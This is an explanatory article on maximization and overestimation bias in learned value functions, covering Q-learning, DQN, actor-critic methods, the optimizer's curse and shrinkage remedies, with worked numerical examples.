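# Overestimation and maximization bias in learned value functions

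## Value functions, bootstrapping and what counts as overestimation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many agents use a value function, a table or neural network that gives an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. These estimates are often too high. One large source of this error is maximization bias, the overestimation that arises when an agent uses the same noisy estimates both to pick the best action and to estimate its value. The agent chooses actions based on these estimates and also learns new estimates from old ones, so errors soon spread from one estimate to others.

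Roulette is a useful test of overestimation because the correct values are easy to work out. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning values, on a simulated roulette table with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away, which ends the game and pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. Each bet leads back to the same table, and the player never runs out of money. After 100,000 rounds of updates, each covering all 171 actions, the algorithm valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A player who kept betting forever would actually lose about $1.05, with later losses counted for less than earlier ones, as in the experiment. The player should therefore walk away, but the learned values rank every bet above doing so. Shrinking the updates on a different schedule lowered the values to between $9.58 and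 $9.64, which are still positive.

### States, rewards and the Q-function

At each time step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment answers with a reward r and a next state s′. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions; it may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, and the return is the discounted sum of everything the agent collects:

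G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The roulette experiment used γ = 0.95, so a loss fourteen bets away counted for about half of a loss now.

The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal value of a state and action is the highest value that any policy can achieve for them. As Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that knew the optimal values could follow an optimal policy just by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This is called the greedy policy. A real agent has only an estimate, Q, so the quality of its greedy policy depends on how well Q ranks the actions.

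### Learning one estimate from another

The direct way to learn a value is to play on to the end of an episode, add up the discounted rewards, and move the estimate towards that sum, which is the Monte Carlo return. It needs complete episodes, and the sums vary a great deal because each depends on a long run of chance events. Bootstrapping is the usual alternative. The agent takes one step, and for everything after that step it uses the value estimate it already has. The number it moves towards is the target, and in Q-learning the update is

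Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [y − Q(s, a)], where y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. If the episode ends at s′, the target is just r.

In a small example from Murphy, three ordinary states lie in a row between two end states, one of which gives a reward of 1 on entry. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. The first episode gives the final step to the goal a value of 1. The second gives the state before it 0.9, and the third gives the state before that 0.81. All three values are correct, but the last two were computed from another estimate rather than directly from a reward. If the first value had mistakenly been 2, the same updates would have produced 1.8 and then 1.62, with the corrections following one episode behind the errors.

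The maximum in the target hides two separate steps. Written out, they are:

1. choose: b = the action a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′)
2. score: y = r + γ Q(s′, b)

This doesn't change the calculation, but it shows that Q-learning uses the same estimates to select an action and to evaluate it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, write the target with one Q-function for selection and another for evaluation, and treat Q-learning as the case in which the two are identical. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) calls this coupling the root cause of the bias. An action whose estimate is too high is more likely to be selected, and it is then evaluated with the same erroneous estimate.

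Sarsa, an older relative of Q-learning's modern variants, has no maximum in its target. It uses the action that the agent's own policy picks next:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π.

Sarsa, named after the data in one update (s, a, r, s′, a′), learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves, whereas Q-learning learns about the greedy policy whatever the agent does. Suppose the next state offers two actions with estimates of 10 and 4, and the agent picks at random one time in ten and greedily otherwise. Q-learning always bootstraps from 10, while Sarsa bootstraps from 10 in 95% of cases and from 4 in the rest, for an average of 9.7. The gap is small because an agent that acts almost greedily on its own estimates usually picks the action with the highest one, so Sarsa usually bootstraps from the maximum even though its formula doesn't include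 one.

### The deep Q-network

A table needs a separate entry for every state, which is unworkable when each state is a screen of pixels. Mnih and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four frames of an Atari video game and outputs one value for each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) details the set-up, which has about 1.5 million parameters, a discount factor of 0.99, and two devices that almost every later method has kept.

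One is the replay buffer, a store of the last million transitions (state, action, reward, next state). Every four steps the algorithm trains on 32 of them drawn at random. This uses each transition several times and avoids training on runs of nearly identical consecutive frames. Q-learning can learn from old transitions because its target does not depend on which policy collected the data. Plain Sarsa cannot, because its target uses the next action, which in an old transition was chosen by an earlier policy.

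The other device is the target network. When a single network supplies both the estimate and the target, each update to the one also shifts the other, and Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". DQN computes its targets from a delayed copy, with parameters θ⁻, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps and leaves alone in between:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).

The copy steadies the learning. It does not separate choosing from scoring, because in DQN the delayed copy does both.

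Neural networks can overestimate values by more than in the roulette example. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can earn a return above 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) used this bound to detect impossible estimates in experiments with several variants of DQN on Atari games. Estimates frequently exceeded a million, then usually fell back below 100. Not all of this error is maximization bias, since the experiments also varied other sources of instability.

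### When an actor takes the place of the maximum

Q-learning has to compare all the actions in the next state. For a robot arm, where an action is a set of torques that can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many to compare. Actor-critic methods get round this with two networks. The actor takes in a state and puts out an action; the critic estimates the Q-function. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the target for the case where the actor puts out a single definite action:

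y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

with delayed copies of both networks on the right-hand side.

This resembles Sarsa in that the critic scores the policy's own action, but the actor learns differently. The algorithm computes which small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor's parameters to produce that change. Repeated many times, this pushes the actor towards whatever action the critic rates highest. The maximization therefore still happens, approximately and gradually, in the actor's training instead of in the target. Fujimoto and colleagues show that overestimation still occurs in this setting.

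Three algorithms of this family are common in the literature. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) combines an actor of this kind with DQN's replay buffer and target networks. TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates in the target. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) samples actions from a learned distribution and counts the randomness of those actions as part of their value.

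### Too high compared with what?

Calling an estimate too high requires a true value to compare it with, and researchers use two different ones.

Nagarajan and colleagues say that Q overestimates at (s, a) when Q(s, a) is greater than the true Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy the estimate is supposed to describe. They use Expected Sarsa to identify that policy for Q-learning. Expected Sarsa averages over the policy's possible next actions, while plain Sarsa samples one. If the policy in that average is the greedy policy of the current estimates, the average reduces to the maximum and the target becomes the Q-learning target. A Q-learning estimate therefore describes the current greedy policy, and it is an overestimate when it exceeds that policy's true value. For an actor-critic method, π is the actor's policy.

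The other comparison is with the optimal value. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) describes overestimation as learned values exceeding the true optimal values, and measures error as the estimate minus the optimal value.

No greedy policy can do better than the optimal policy, so an estimate above the optimal value is also above the greedy policy's value. But an estimate can be above the greedy policy's value without exceeding the optimal value. Suppose state A has a single action, which gives no reward and leads to state B. In B the agent can go left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 6. Either choice ends the episode, and there is no discounting. If the agent estimates 5 for left and 8 for right, the greedy policy goes right and receives 6. Q-learning gives the move from A a value of 8, which is above that 6 but below the optimal value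 of 10.

| | Left, in B | Right, in B | The move from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| True value under the greedy policy | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Optimal value | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The agent estimates a value of 8 in A but will get 6, so it overestimates by 2. The optimal value is 10, so someone who compared the estimate only with the optimal value would wrongly conclude that the agent underestimates by 2.

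Under the greedy standard, the value an estimate is compared with can jump. Suppose the estimate for left in B rises from 5 to 9. The greedy policy now goes left and earns 10, so the unchanged estimate of 8 in A turns from an overestimate into an underestimate. The optimal value doesn't change with the estimates, which makes it easier to prove theorems about. Lee splits the error into its positive and negative parts and derives an upper bound for each. The guaranteed rate at which positive errors shrink can be slower than the rate for negative ones, which fits the idea that the maximum makes positive errors persist. Lee points out that these are bounds and that a particular run of Q-learning need not show the difference, although he constructs examples that do.

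The greedy standard is the practical one in experiments, because nobody knows the optimal values of most Atari games, but researchers can run the learned policy and measure its returns. The 2016 paper by van Hasselt and colleagues uses both standards. Its theorem concerns estimates that exceed the optimal value, and its Atari plots compare the estimates with the returns of the learned policy. In the roulette example, the choice of standard makes no practical difference. A bet is worth −$1.05 if the player goes on betting and about −$0.05 if the player walks away afterwards, and an estimate of $22.65 is far above either.

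### Why uneven error does the damage

The average size of the overestimation is a poor guide to how much harm it does. If every estimate is too high by the same amount c, the c cancels when the greedy policy compares Q(s, a) + c with Q(s, b) + c, so the agent acts as it would with correct values. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 9, adding 5 to both gives 15 and 14, and the agent still chooses the better one. If only the second estimate is too high, by 2, the estimates are 10 and 11, and the agent chooses the worse action even though the average error is 1 instead of 5.

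Bootstrapping also tends to make a uniform error uneven. Suppose an agent can either stop, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or continue, which has a true value of 4.5. If γ is 0.9 and every estimate is 10 too high, the estimates are 15 and 14.5, and the agent correctly prefers to stop. One Q-learning update then replaces each estimate with its target. Stopping has no next state, so its estimate falls to the correct value of 5. Continuing bootstraps from a next state whose estimate is still 10 too high, so its estimate becomes 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, and the agent now prefers to continue. Further updates would remove the excess if no new error came in, but the agent would choose wrongly in the meantime.

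The roulette values follow the same pattern. The values of all 170 bets lie within four cents of one another, so the error is nearly uniform among the bets and hardly affects which one looks best. Walking away is the only action that ends the game, and its true value is exactly $0. The error matters when a bet is compared with walking away, because it is more than $22 for the bets and zero for walking away.

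In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), DQN overestimated slightly on Pong and still played it optimally. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates climbed to extreme values. Something else could have caused the drop, such as the general instability of training networks on replayed data. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute it to overestimation because learning on both games became much steadier when they changed only the target, using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it.

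## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Maximization bias appears even without a learning agent, in any single decision where someone estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and expects to get that much. That expectation tends to be too high, even if each estimate is correct on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its value has been overestimated.

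Suppose there are m options with true values μ₁, …, μₘ and estimates V₁, …, Vₘ. An estimate is unbiased if E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ, where E is the average over many repetitions of the estimation with the true values fixed.

### Jensen's inequality

For unbiased estimates,

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max μᵢ.

This overestimation is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. For such a function, the average output is at least the output at the average input. The maximum is a convex function of the estimates, so the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the average estimates. Van Hasselt used the same inequality to explain why Q-learning overestimates.

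For a direct proof, let j be the option with the highest true value, μⱼ, and let Vⱼ be its estimate. In every repetition the highest estimate is at least Vⱼ, so its average is at least the average of Vⱼ, which is μⱼ. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest estimate has no bias if and only if every option that is best, or tied for best, has the highest estimate with probability one. If two options are worth 10 and 0 and no error exceeds 4, the better option always gets the higher estimate, so there is no bias. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so they always leave some bias, though it may be tiny. If two options tie for best, any independent noise in their estimates causes bias.

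### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who repeatedly picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that is $100,000, the average disappointment is $85,000.

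When the true values differ, the disappointment has two parts:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) = [V(chosen) − μ(best)] + [μ(best) − μ(chosen)].

The disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate is that estimate minus the option's true value, and it has two parts. The first is the highest estimate minus the best true value, which is zero or more on average by Jensen's inequality if the estimates are unbiased. The second is the value lost by choosing the wrong option, which is never negative. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this in much the same way.

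Mistaking one part of the expected disappointment for the whole changes the figure considerably. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for Δ = 1. After Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out a mistake, they corrected the figure to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation model (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

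| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The printed figures match the excess over the best true value. At a separation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 more than the best option is worth. But the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, a disappointment of 0.54 relative to its estimate. Reinforcement learning measures overestimation against either the optimal value, which gives 0.22 here, or the value of the greedy choice, which gives 0.54. Ben-Haim reprints the old column in notes dated twelve years after the correction.

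### More options, more bias

When all options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds that value by an average of 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, with each additional option adding less than the one before. For thirty options, the average is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

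A standard argument puts a ceiling on this growth. Let M be the largest of m normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number λ,

exp(λ E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ m exp(λ²σ²/2).

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the exponential function. The right-hand step replaces the largest of m positive terms with the sum of all of them, each of which averages exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln m)/λ + λσ²/2, and this is smallest when λ = √(2 ln m)/σ. The result is

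E[M] ≤ σ √(2 ln m).

The ceiling also applies when the true values differ, because the error in the chosen estimate cannot be larger than the largest error among all the estimates. The ceiling is 2.15σ for ten options and 3.72σ for a thousand, so it less than doubles when the number of options grows a hundredfold.

The bias can still be large if each estimate rests on little data. Van Hasselt simulated 1,000 web advertisements that all had a true click rate of 50%, each shown to 100 visitors. The standard deviation of each estimated rate is 5 percentage points, and the ceiling on the bias is 18.6 points. The highest estimated rate was more than 15 points too high.

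Errors that are usually small but occasionally huge can push the average overestimate above the limit for normally distributed errors. A 1985 bound by Aven, which van Hasselt quotes, holds for errors of any distribution. If the errors of all m estimates have the same standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by at most σ√(m − 1) on average, or 3σ for ten options.

### Errors that the options share

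The errors in different estimates are often not independent. For instance, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one overshoots by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always have the same sign, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. If they always have opposite signs, one estimate is always too high, and the chooser always picks it.

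When the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, each error is the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which option has the highest estimate. The bias therefore comes only from the private parts, and is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.75, the bias in the example of three worthless options falls from 0.85 to about 0.42.

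### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea first became widely known through auctions. The oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) once won every lease it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. It asked three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to prevent a repeat, and they published a paper in 1971. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, traces the term "winner's curse" to that paper.

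The winner's curse arises when rival bidders each estimate the value of one item that is worth the same to all of them. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, and predicts that the average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. If each bidder is equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the others, the highest of five guesses is too high 97% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*. In the auction experiments reported in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), the curse grew with both the number of bidders and the uncertainty about the item's value.

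The optimizer's curse involves one chooser and several options, whose true values may differ. The statistics are similar to those of an auction, but the remedies differ. A bidder usually sees only one estimate and has to work out how much to bid from what winning would imply about the rivals' estimates, whereas a single chooser sees all the estimates and has no rivals. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the error is in the forecast of the decision's outcome, which is too optimistic even when nobody could have chosen better with the same information.

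Decision analysts have described the problem in several contexts. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects, and take the term "postdecision surprise" from a 1984 article by Harrison and March. In 2007 Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently published an analysis of decision trees, where the error arises each time the analyst picks the branch that looks better and then averages the results.

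### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the option's true value before anyone has estimated it. If the prior is normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m₀ + w (V − m₀), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves noisy estimates further. The chooser then picks the option with the highest corrected value.

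Suppose the options' true values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 14 with an error standard deviation of 1, and option B has an estimate of 18 with an error standard deviation of 6. Shrinking each estimate toward the mean gives 13.6 for A, with weight w = 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10, and 11.6 for B, with w = 9/(9 + 36) = 9/45. A is therefore the better choice, although B has the higher raw estimate. If both errors had the same standard deviation, shrinking would keep the options in the same order and only lower the forecast for each.

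A raw estimate is unbiased given the true value, but the chooser knows only the estimates. The remedy therefore replaces each raw estimate with the option's average true value given all the estimates. These estimates also determine which option the chooser takes, so the choice adds no further information about that option's true value, and the average disappointment is zero.

All this requires the right prior and the right error variances, and Ben-Haim objects: "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function.) If the true values in the example really have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a chooser who assumes something else can end up with the wrong option and a forecast that is again too high:

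| Assumed prior mean | Assumed standard deviation | A, corrected | B, corrected | Choice | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13.6 | 11.6 | A | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 14.0 | 15.5 | B | 3.9 |
| 16 | 3 | 14.2 | 16.4 | B | 4.8 |

A prior that is too wide hardly shrinks the noisy estimate, while one that is too narrow pulls even good estimates most of the way to the prior mean. An analyst with records of many similar decisions can learn the prior from that data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that does this for large collections of experiments. The model combines one overall spread for the true effects with a separate factor for each experiment, so the amount of shrinkage can vary between experiments.

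A prior that looks neutral can still be badly wrong about the maximum. Van Hasselt considers two options that each succeed half the time, with two trials of each. He gives each success rate a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and estimates the higher rate from the resulting distributions. The estimate averages 0.658 although both true rates are 0.5, because two independent uniform priors put the expected higher rate at about 0.67 before any trial. Van Hasselt reports a slightly smaller average, 0.656, for simply taking the higher observed rate, and concludes that the Bayesian estimate is worse. The correct average is 0.688, since the higher observed rate is 1 with probability 7/16, 0.5 with probability 8/16 and 0 with probability 1/16. The Bayesian estimate is therefore slightly better, but most of the bias remains.

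### Why no estimator is unbiased in every case

A Bayesian estimate with a correct prior is right on average over the cases the prior describes. An estimator of the highest expected value meets a stricter standard if it is right on average in each case separately, whatever the true distributions are. Van Hasselt calls this a general unbiased estimator and reports that none exists for most classes of distributions of interest. Blumenthal and Cohen proved this in 1968 for two normal distributions, and Dhariyal and colleagues extended the result in 1985 to any larger number of options and a broader range of distributions. *Estimating Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation* (D'Eramo et al., 2016) lists the binomial and beta distributions among those covered.

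If two options have normally distributed samples, and one mean is fixed at 0 while the other rises from below 0 to above it, the higher of the two means stays at 0 and then climbs. Its graph has a sharp corner. An estimator's average output has no such corner, because a small change in the mean changes the probabilities of the possible samples smoothly. The average output therefore cannot equal the higher mean at every point, so any estimator is biased for some values of the changing mean.

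An estimator can still be unbiased for particular true values. For example, using half the samples to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value gives no bias if all the options are equally good. If the method might choose a worse option, its estimate is too low on average.

The least biased estimator is not always the most accurate, because error also depends on how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. In another of van Hasselt's simulations, 300,000 visitors saw advertisements with true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. With 30 advertisements, the plain maximum was more accurate than any of the sample-splitting methods he tried. It was the least accurate with 3,000 advertisements, when each estimate used a hundredth as much data and many of the true rates were nearly equal.

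### Judging a decision with the model that made it

The same bias affects organisations that fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use it again to predict how much the policy will help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers of this kind from the journal *Management Science*. They use "winner's curse" to mean the optimizer's curse, as many statisticians do. In 53 of the papers, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and in 35 of those, the same model had chosen the policy.

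To see how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations to get as many as possible into work. In the simulation, a refugee's characteristics and the location each affected the chance of a job, but no type of refugee did especially well in any particular place. With every location full, no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%, while published studies of real refugee data had reported 22% to 75%. The published policies may still work, but a gain of that size in a model's own predictions is weak evidence that they do.

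One precaution is to fit one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. This removes errors that differ between the two samples, but not errors that both models share. In an example from the same paper, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, then drops to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the benefit peaks at 1, at 99% of the maximum dose. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data on randomly chosen doses, is off by less than 0.015 at every dose up to the peak. But a policy chosen using this line would give the maximum dose, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same and make the same false prediction.

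Bastani and colleagues also evaluated the new policy using actual outcomes. They counted only the refugees who had already been placed by chance in the location the policy would choose, and gave more weight to those whose placement was less likely. This estimate is unbiased, but with 43 locations, so few refugees qualified that it was too noisy to show whether the policy helped.

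## How approximation error and bootstrapping enlarge the bias

A Q-learning agent uses the highest estimated action value in a target, updates an estimate toward that target, and later uses the updated estimate in other targets. The bias can therefore spread from state to state, whereas in a one-time decision it would affect only that decision. The resulting bias is often many times larger than the error introduced by any single target.

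### How a constant bias adds up

Suppose that taking the maximum adds an average error of b to every target, on top of any error already in the estimates. If the existing estimates are all too high by e, a new target is too high by b + γe, and a full round of updates replaces e with that sum. Starting from correct estimates, the error after k rounds is

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᵏ⁻¹b = b (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

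As k grows, the error approaches b/(1 − γ). For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, a hundred times the bias in one target, and the error reaches half that limit in 69 rounds. With the same b and γ = 0.9, the limit is only 1.

This assumes that b stays constant. If an agent stores its values in a table and averages the noise away, b shrinks towards zero, so Q-learning can overestimate for a long time and still converge to the optimal values.

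In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) studied a small problem with a discount factor of 0.9. Each time they computed a target, they added fresh random errors with mean zero to the next state's values, so the noise did not fade. Q-learning targets settled above the optimal values. Sarsa-style targets, which average over the policy's actions, hardly moved because the errors cancelled out.

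The average error also cannot turn negative if it starts at zero, at least when the values are stored in a table and the learning rate is constant. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) proves this by comparing Q-learning with an imaginary learner that receives the same noise but always bootstraps from the optimal action. That learner never takes a maximum, so its average error stays at zero. Q-learning's estimates never fall below the imaginary learner's, because the maximum is at least as high as the estimate for the optimal action.

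### How far off one target can be

The size of b depends on the errors in the next state's estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for a state with m equally good actions, where a function approximator, such as a neural network, adds an independent error to each estimate. They took every error between −ε and ε to be equally likely. The largest of m such random numbers between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −ε to ε gives an average of ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), and the target discounts it once:

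bias in the target = γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.1, errors of this kind can raise the maximum by an average of at most 0.067 before discounting. The bias falls to zero if the best action is worth more than every other action by over 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to the upper limit in robot navigation, where several movements are often about equally good, and nearer zero in games, where few moves are good.

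Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) derived a lower limit that involves no probabilities at all. All m actions in a state again have the same optimal value V, and there are at least two of them. The errors of the estimates add up to zero across the actions, but they are not all zero, and their mean square is C. Then

max Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

The errors may come from any source and depend on one another. Since they add up to zero, some must be positive, and the theorem gives the smallest possible value of the largest error. This minimum occurs when m − 1 estimates are slightly too high and one is far too low. With ten actions and C = 1, nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3. With two actions and C = 1, the errors must be 1 and −1, so the highest estimate is too high by 1.

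The lower limit falls as m grows because the positive errors can be spread over more actions. But typical errors are much less lopsided, and the typical bias rises with m, as with independent normal errors. The theorem also requires equal optimal values. If one action is better than the rest and its estimate is too low, the maximum can also be too low.

### Overestimation without any noise

Overestimation does not require random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with a one-dimensional state and ten actions that were equally good in each state. The true value was a smooth curve, sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in another. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at integer states from −6 to 6, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time (−5 and −4 for one action, −4 and −3 for the next, and so on).

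The ten polynomials differed because the gaps between their samples differed. In almost every state at least one of them was above the true curve, so the maximum was too high almost everywhere. A polynomial of degree 6 was not flexible enough to pass through all its samples. A polynomial of degree 9 was, but it was further from the true curve between samples, and the overestimation got worse.

A larger network may therefore fit its training data better and still produce a larger maximum in states it has rarely seen. The demonstration involved no bootstrapping. An agent that used these maxima as learning targets would also spread the errors to its value estimates for earlier states.

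### When states far from the goal look better

Bias that accumulates with distance can reverse the order of the values. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Counting back from the goal, the correct values are 1, γ, γ² and so on, so an agent finds the goal by moving towards higher values. Now suppose every maximum is too high by c. The action before the last gets a value of γ(1 + c), and if this is more than 1, being further away looks better. Thrun and Schwartz conclude that Q-learning should fail in this case when

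γ > 1/(1 + c).

In the five-action example, c = 0.067, so the limit on γ is about 0.94. With γ = 0.99, the values would rise from 1 at the goal towards 6.6 far from it.

On a long path, a single inflated target can be enough to make the worse action look better. The correct values of actions L − 1 and L steps from the goal differ by γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ. This gap is small if γ is close to 1, because an extra step then barely reduces the value, or if γ is low, because both values are then close to zero. With five actions and ε = 0.05, only discount factors between about 0.80 and 0.95 leave a wide enough gap on a path of ten steps. On a path of sixty steps, no discount factor leaves a wide enough gap unless ε is below 0.0094.

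Thrun and Schwartz tested six function approximators on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The most successful one failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Another, a neural network, often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1. The robot task broke several of the theory's assumptions, including that errors are independent, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact limits. Thrun and Schwartz's suggested remedies included making the approximator predict low values wherever data are sparse.

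### Why the roulette values stayed so high

The roulette experiment described at the start had no function approximator, so its error came entirely from random rewards, taking the maximum, and bootstrapping. A dollar bet on a single number wins $35 with probability 1/38 and otherwise loses the dollar. The standard deviation of the result is about $5.76, over a hundred times the average loss.

Van Hasselt started every estimate at $0, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n for the nth update. With this rate, each estimate is the plain average of all its targets so far. Every bet leads back to the same table, so every bet's target contains the same maximum:

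estimate for a bet = average reward from that bet + 0.95 × average of all earlier maxima.

Bets can differ only in their average rewards. After 100,000 rounds, the average reward of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of less than two cents, which is why the bets ended within four cents of one another. The roughly $22 they share comes from the earlier maxima.

Most of the bias arises early in training. The first update has a learning rate of 1, so if a single-number bet wins in that round, its estimate becomes $35. In the second round, every bet's target includes 0.95 × $35 = $33.25. The learning rate is now 1/2, so about $16.60 of this is added to every estimate, including those of bets that have lost twice. Later rounds average the rewards over more spins and add much less new bias, but the targets already contain the inflated values.

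They then fade extremely slowly. If all the bets are too high by E, their next targets are too high by γE, and an update with a learning rate of 1/n leaves an error of

(1 − (1 − γ)/n) E.

Over n updates, these factors multiply to roughly n to the power −(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, the exponent is −0.05, and about 56% of an early error remains after 100,000 updates. Halving the original error takes about a million updates, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 10²⁰.

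Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with a learning rate of 1/n, the time Q-learning needs to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With a rate of 1/n^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially.

Van Hasselt also tried a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which would leave only about 10% of an early error after 100,000 updates. The estimated values of the bets still ended above $9.50. A higher learning rate gives more weight to recent spins, so the estimates stay noisier and taking the maximum keeps adding new bias. Double Q-learning, which chooses an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, approached the correct values much faster.

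### Learning rates and discount factors

A constant learning rate α shrinks old errors even faster. Each update multiplies a shared error by 1 − α(1 − γ), so with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.95 the error halves in about 280 updates. But the noise in the estimates never averages out completely.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured both effects on a nine-square grid that van Hasselt had also used. Each move before the goal gives −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the goal gives 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the correct value of the best first move is 0.36. Q-learning with a decaying learning rate overestimated it by 14.43, and a constant rate of 0.05 reduced the error to 0.095. Lowering the discount factor to 0.6 instead reduced the error to 1.25.

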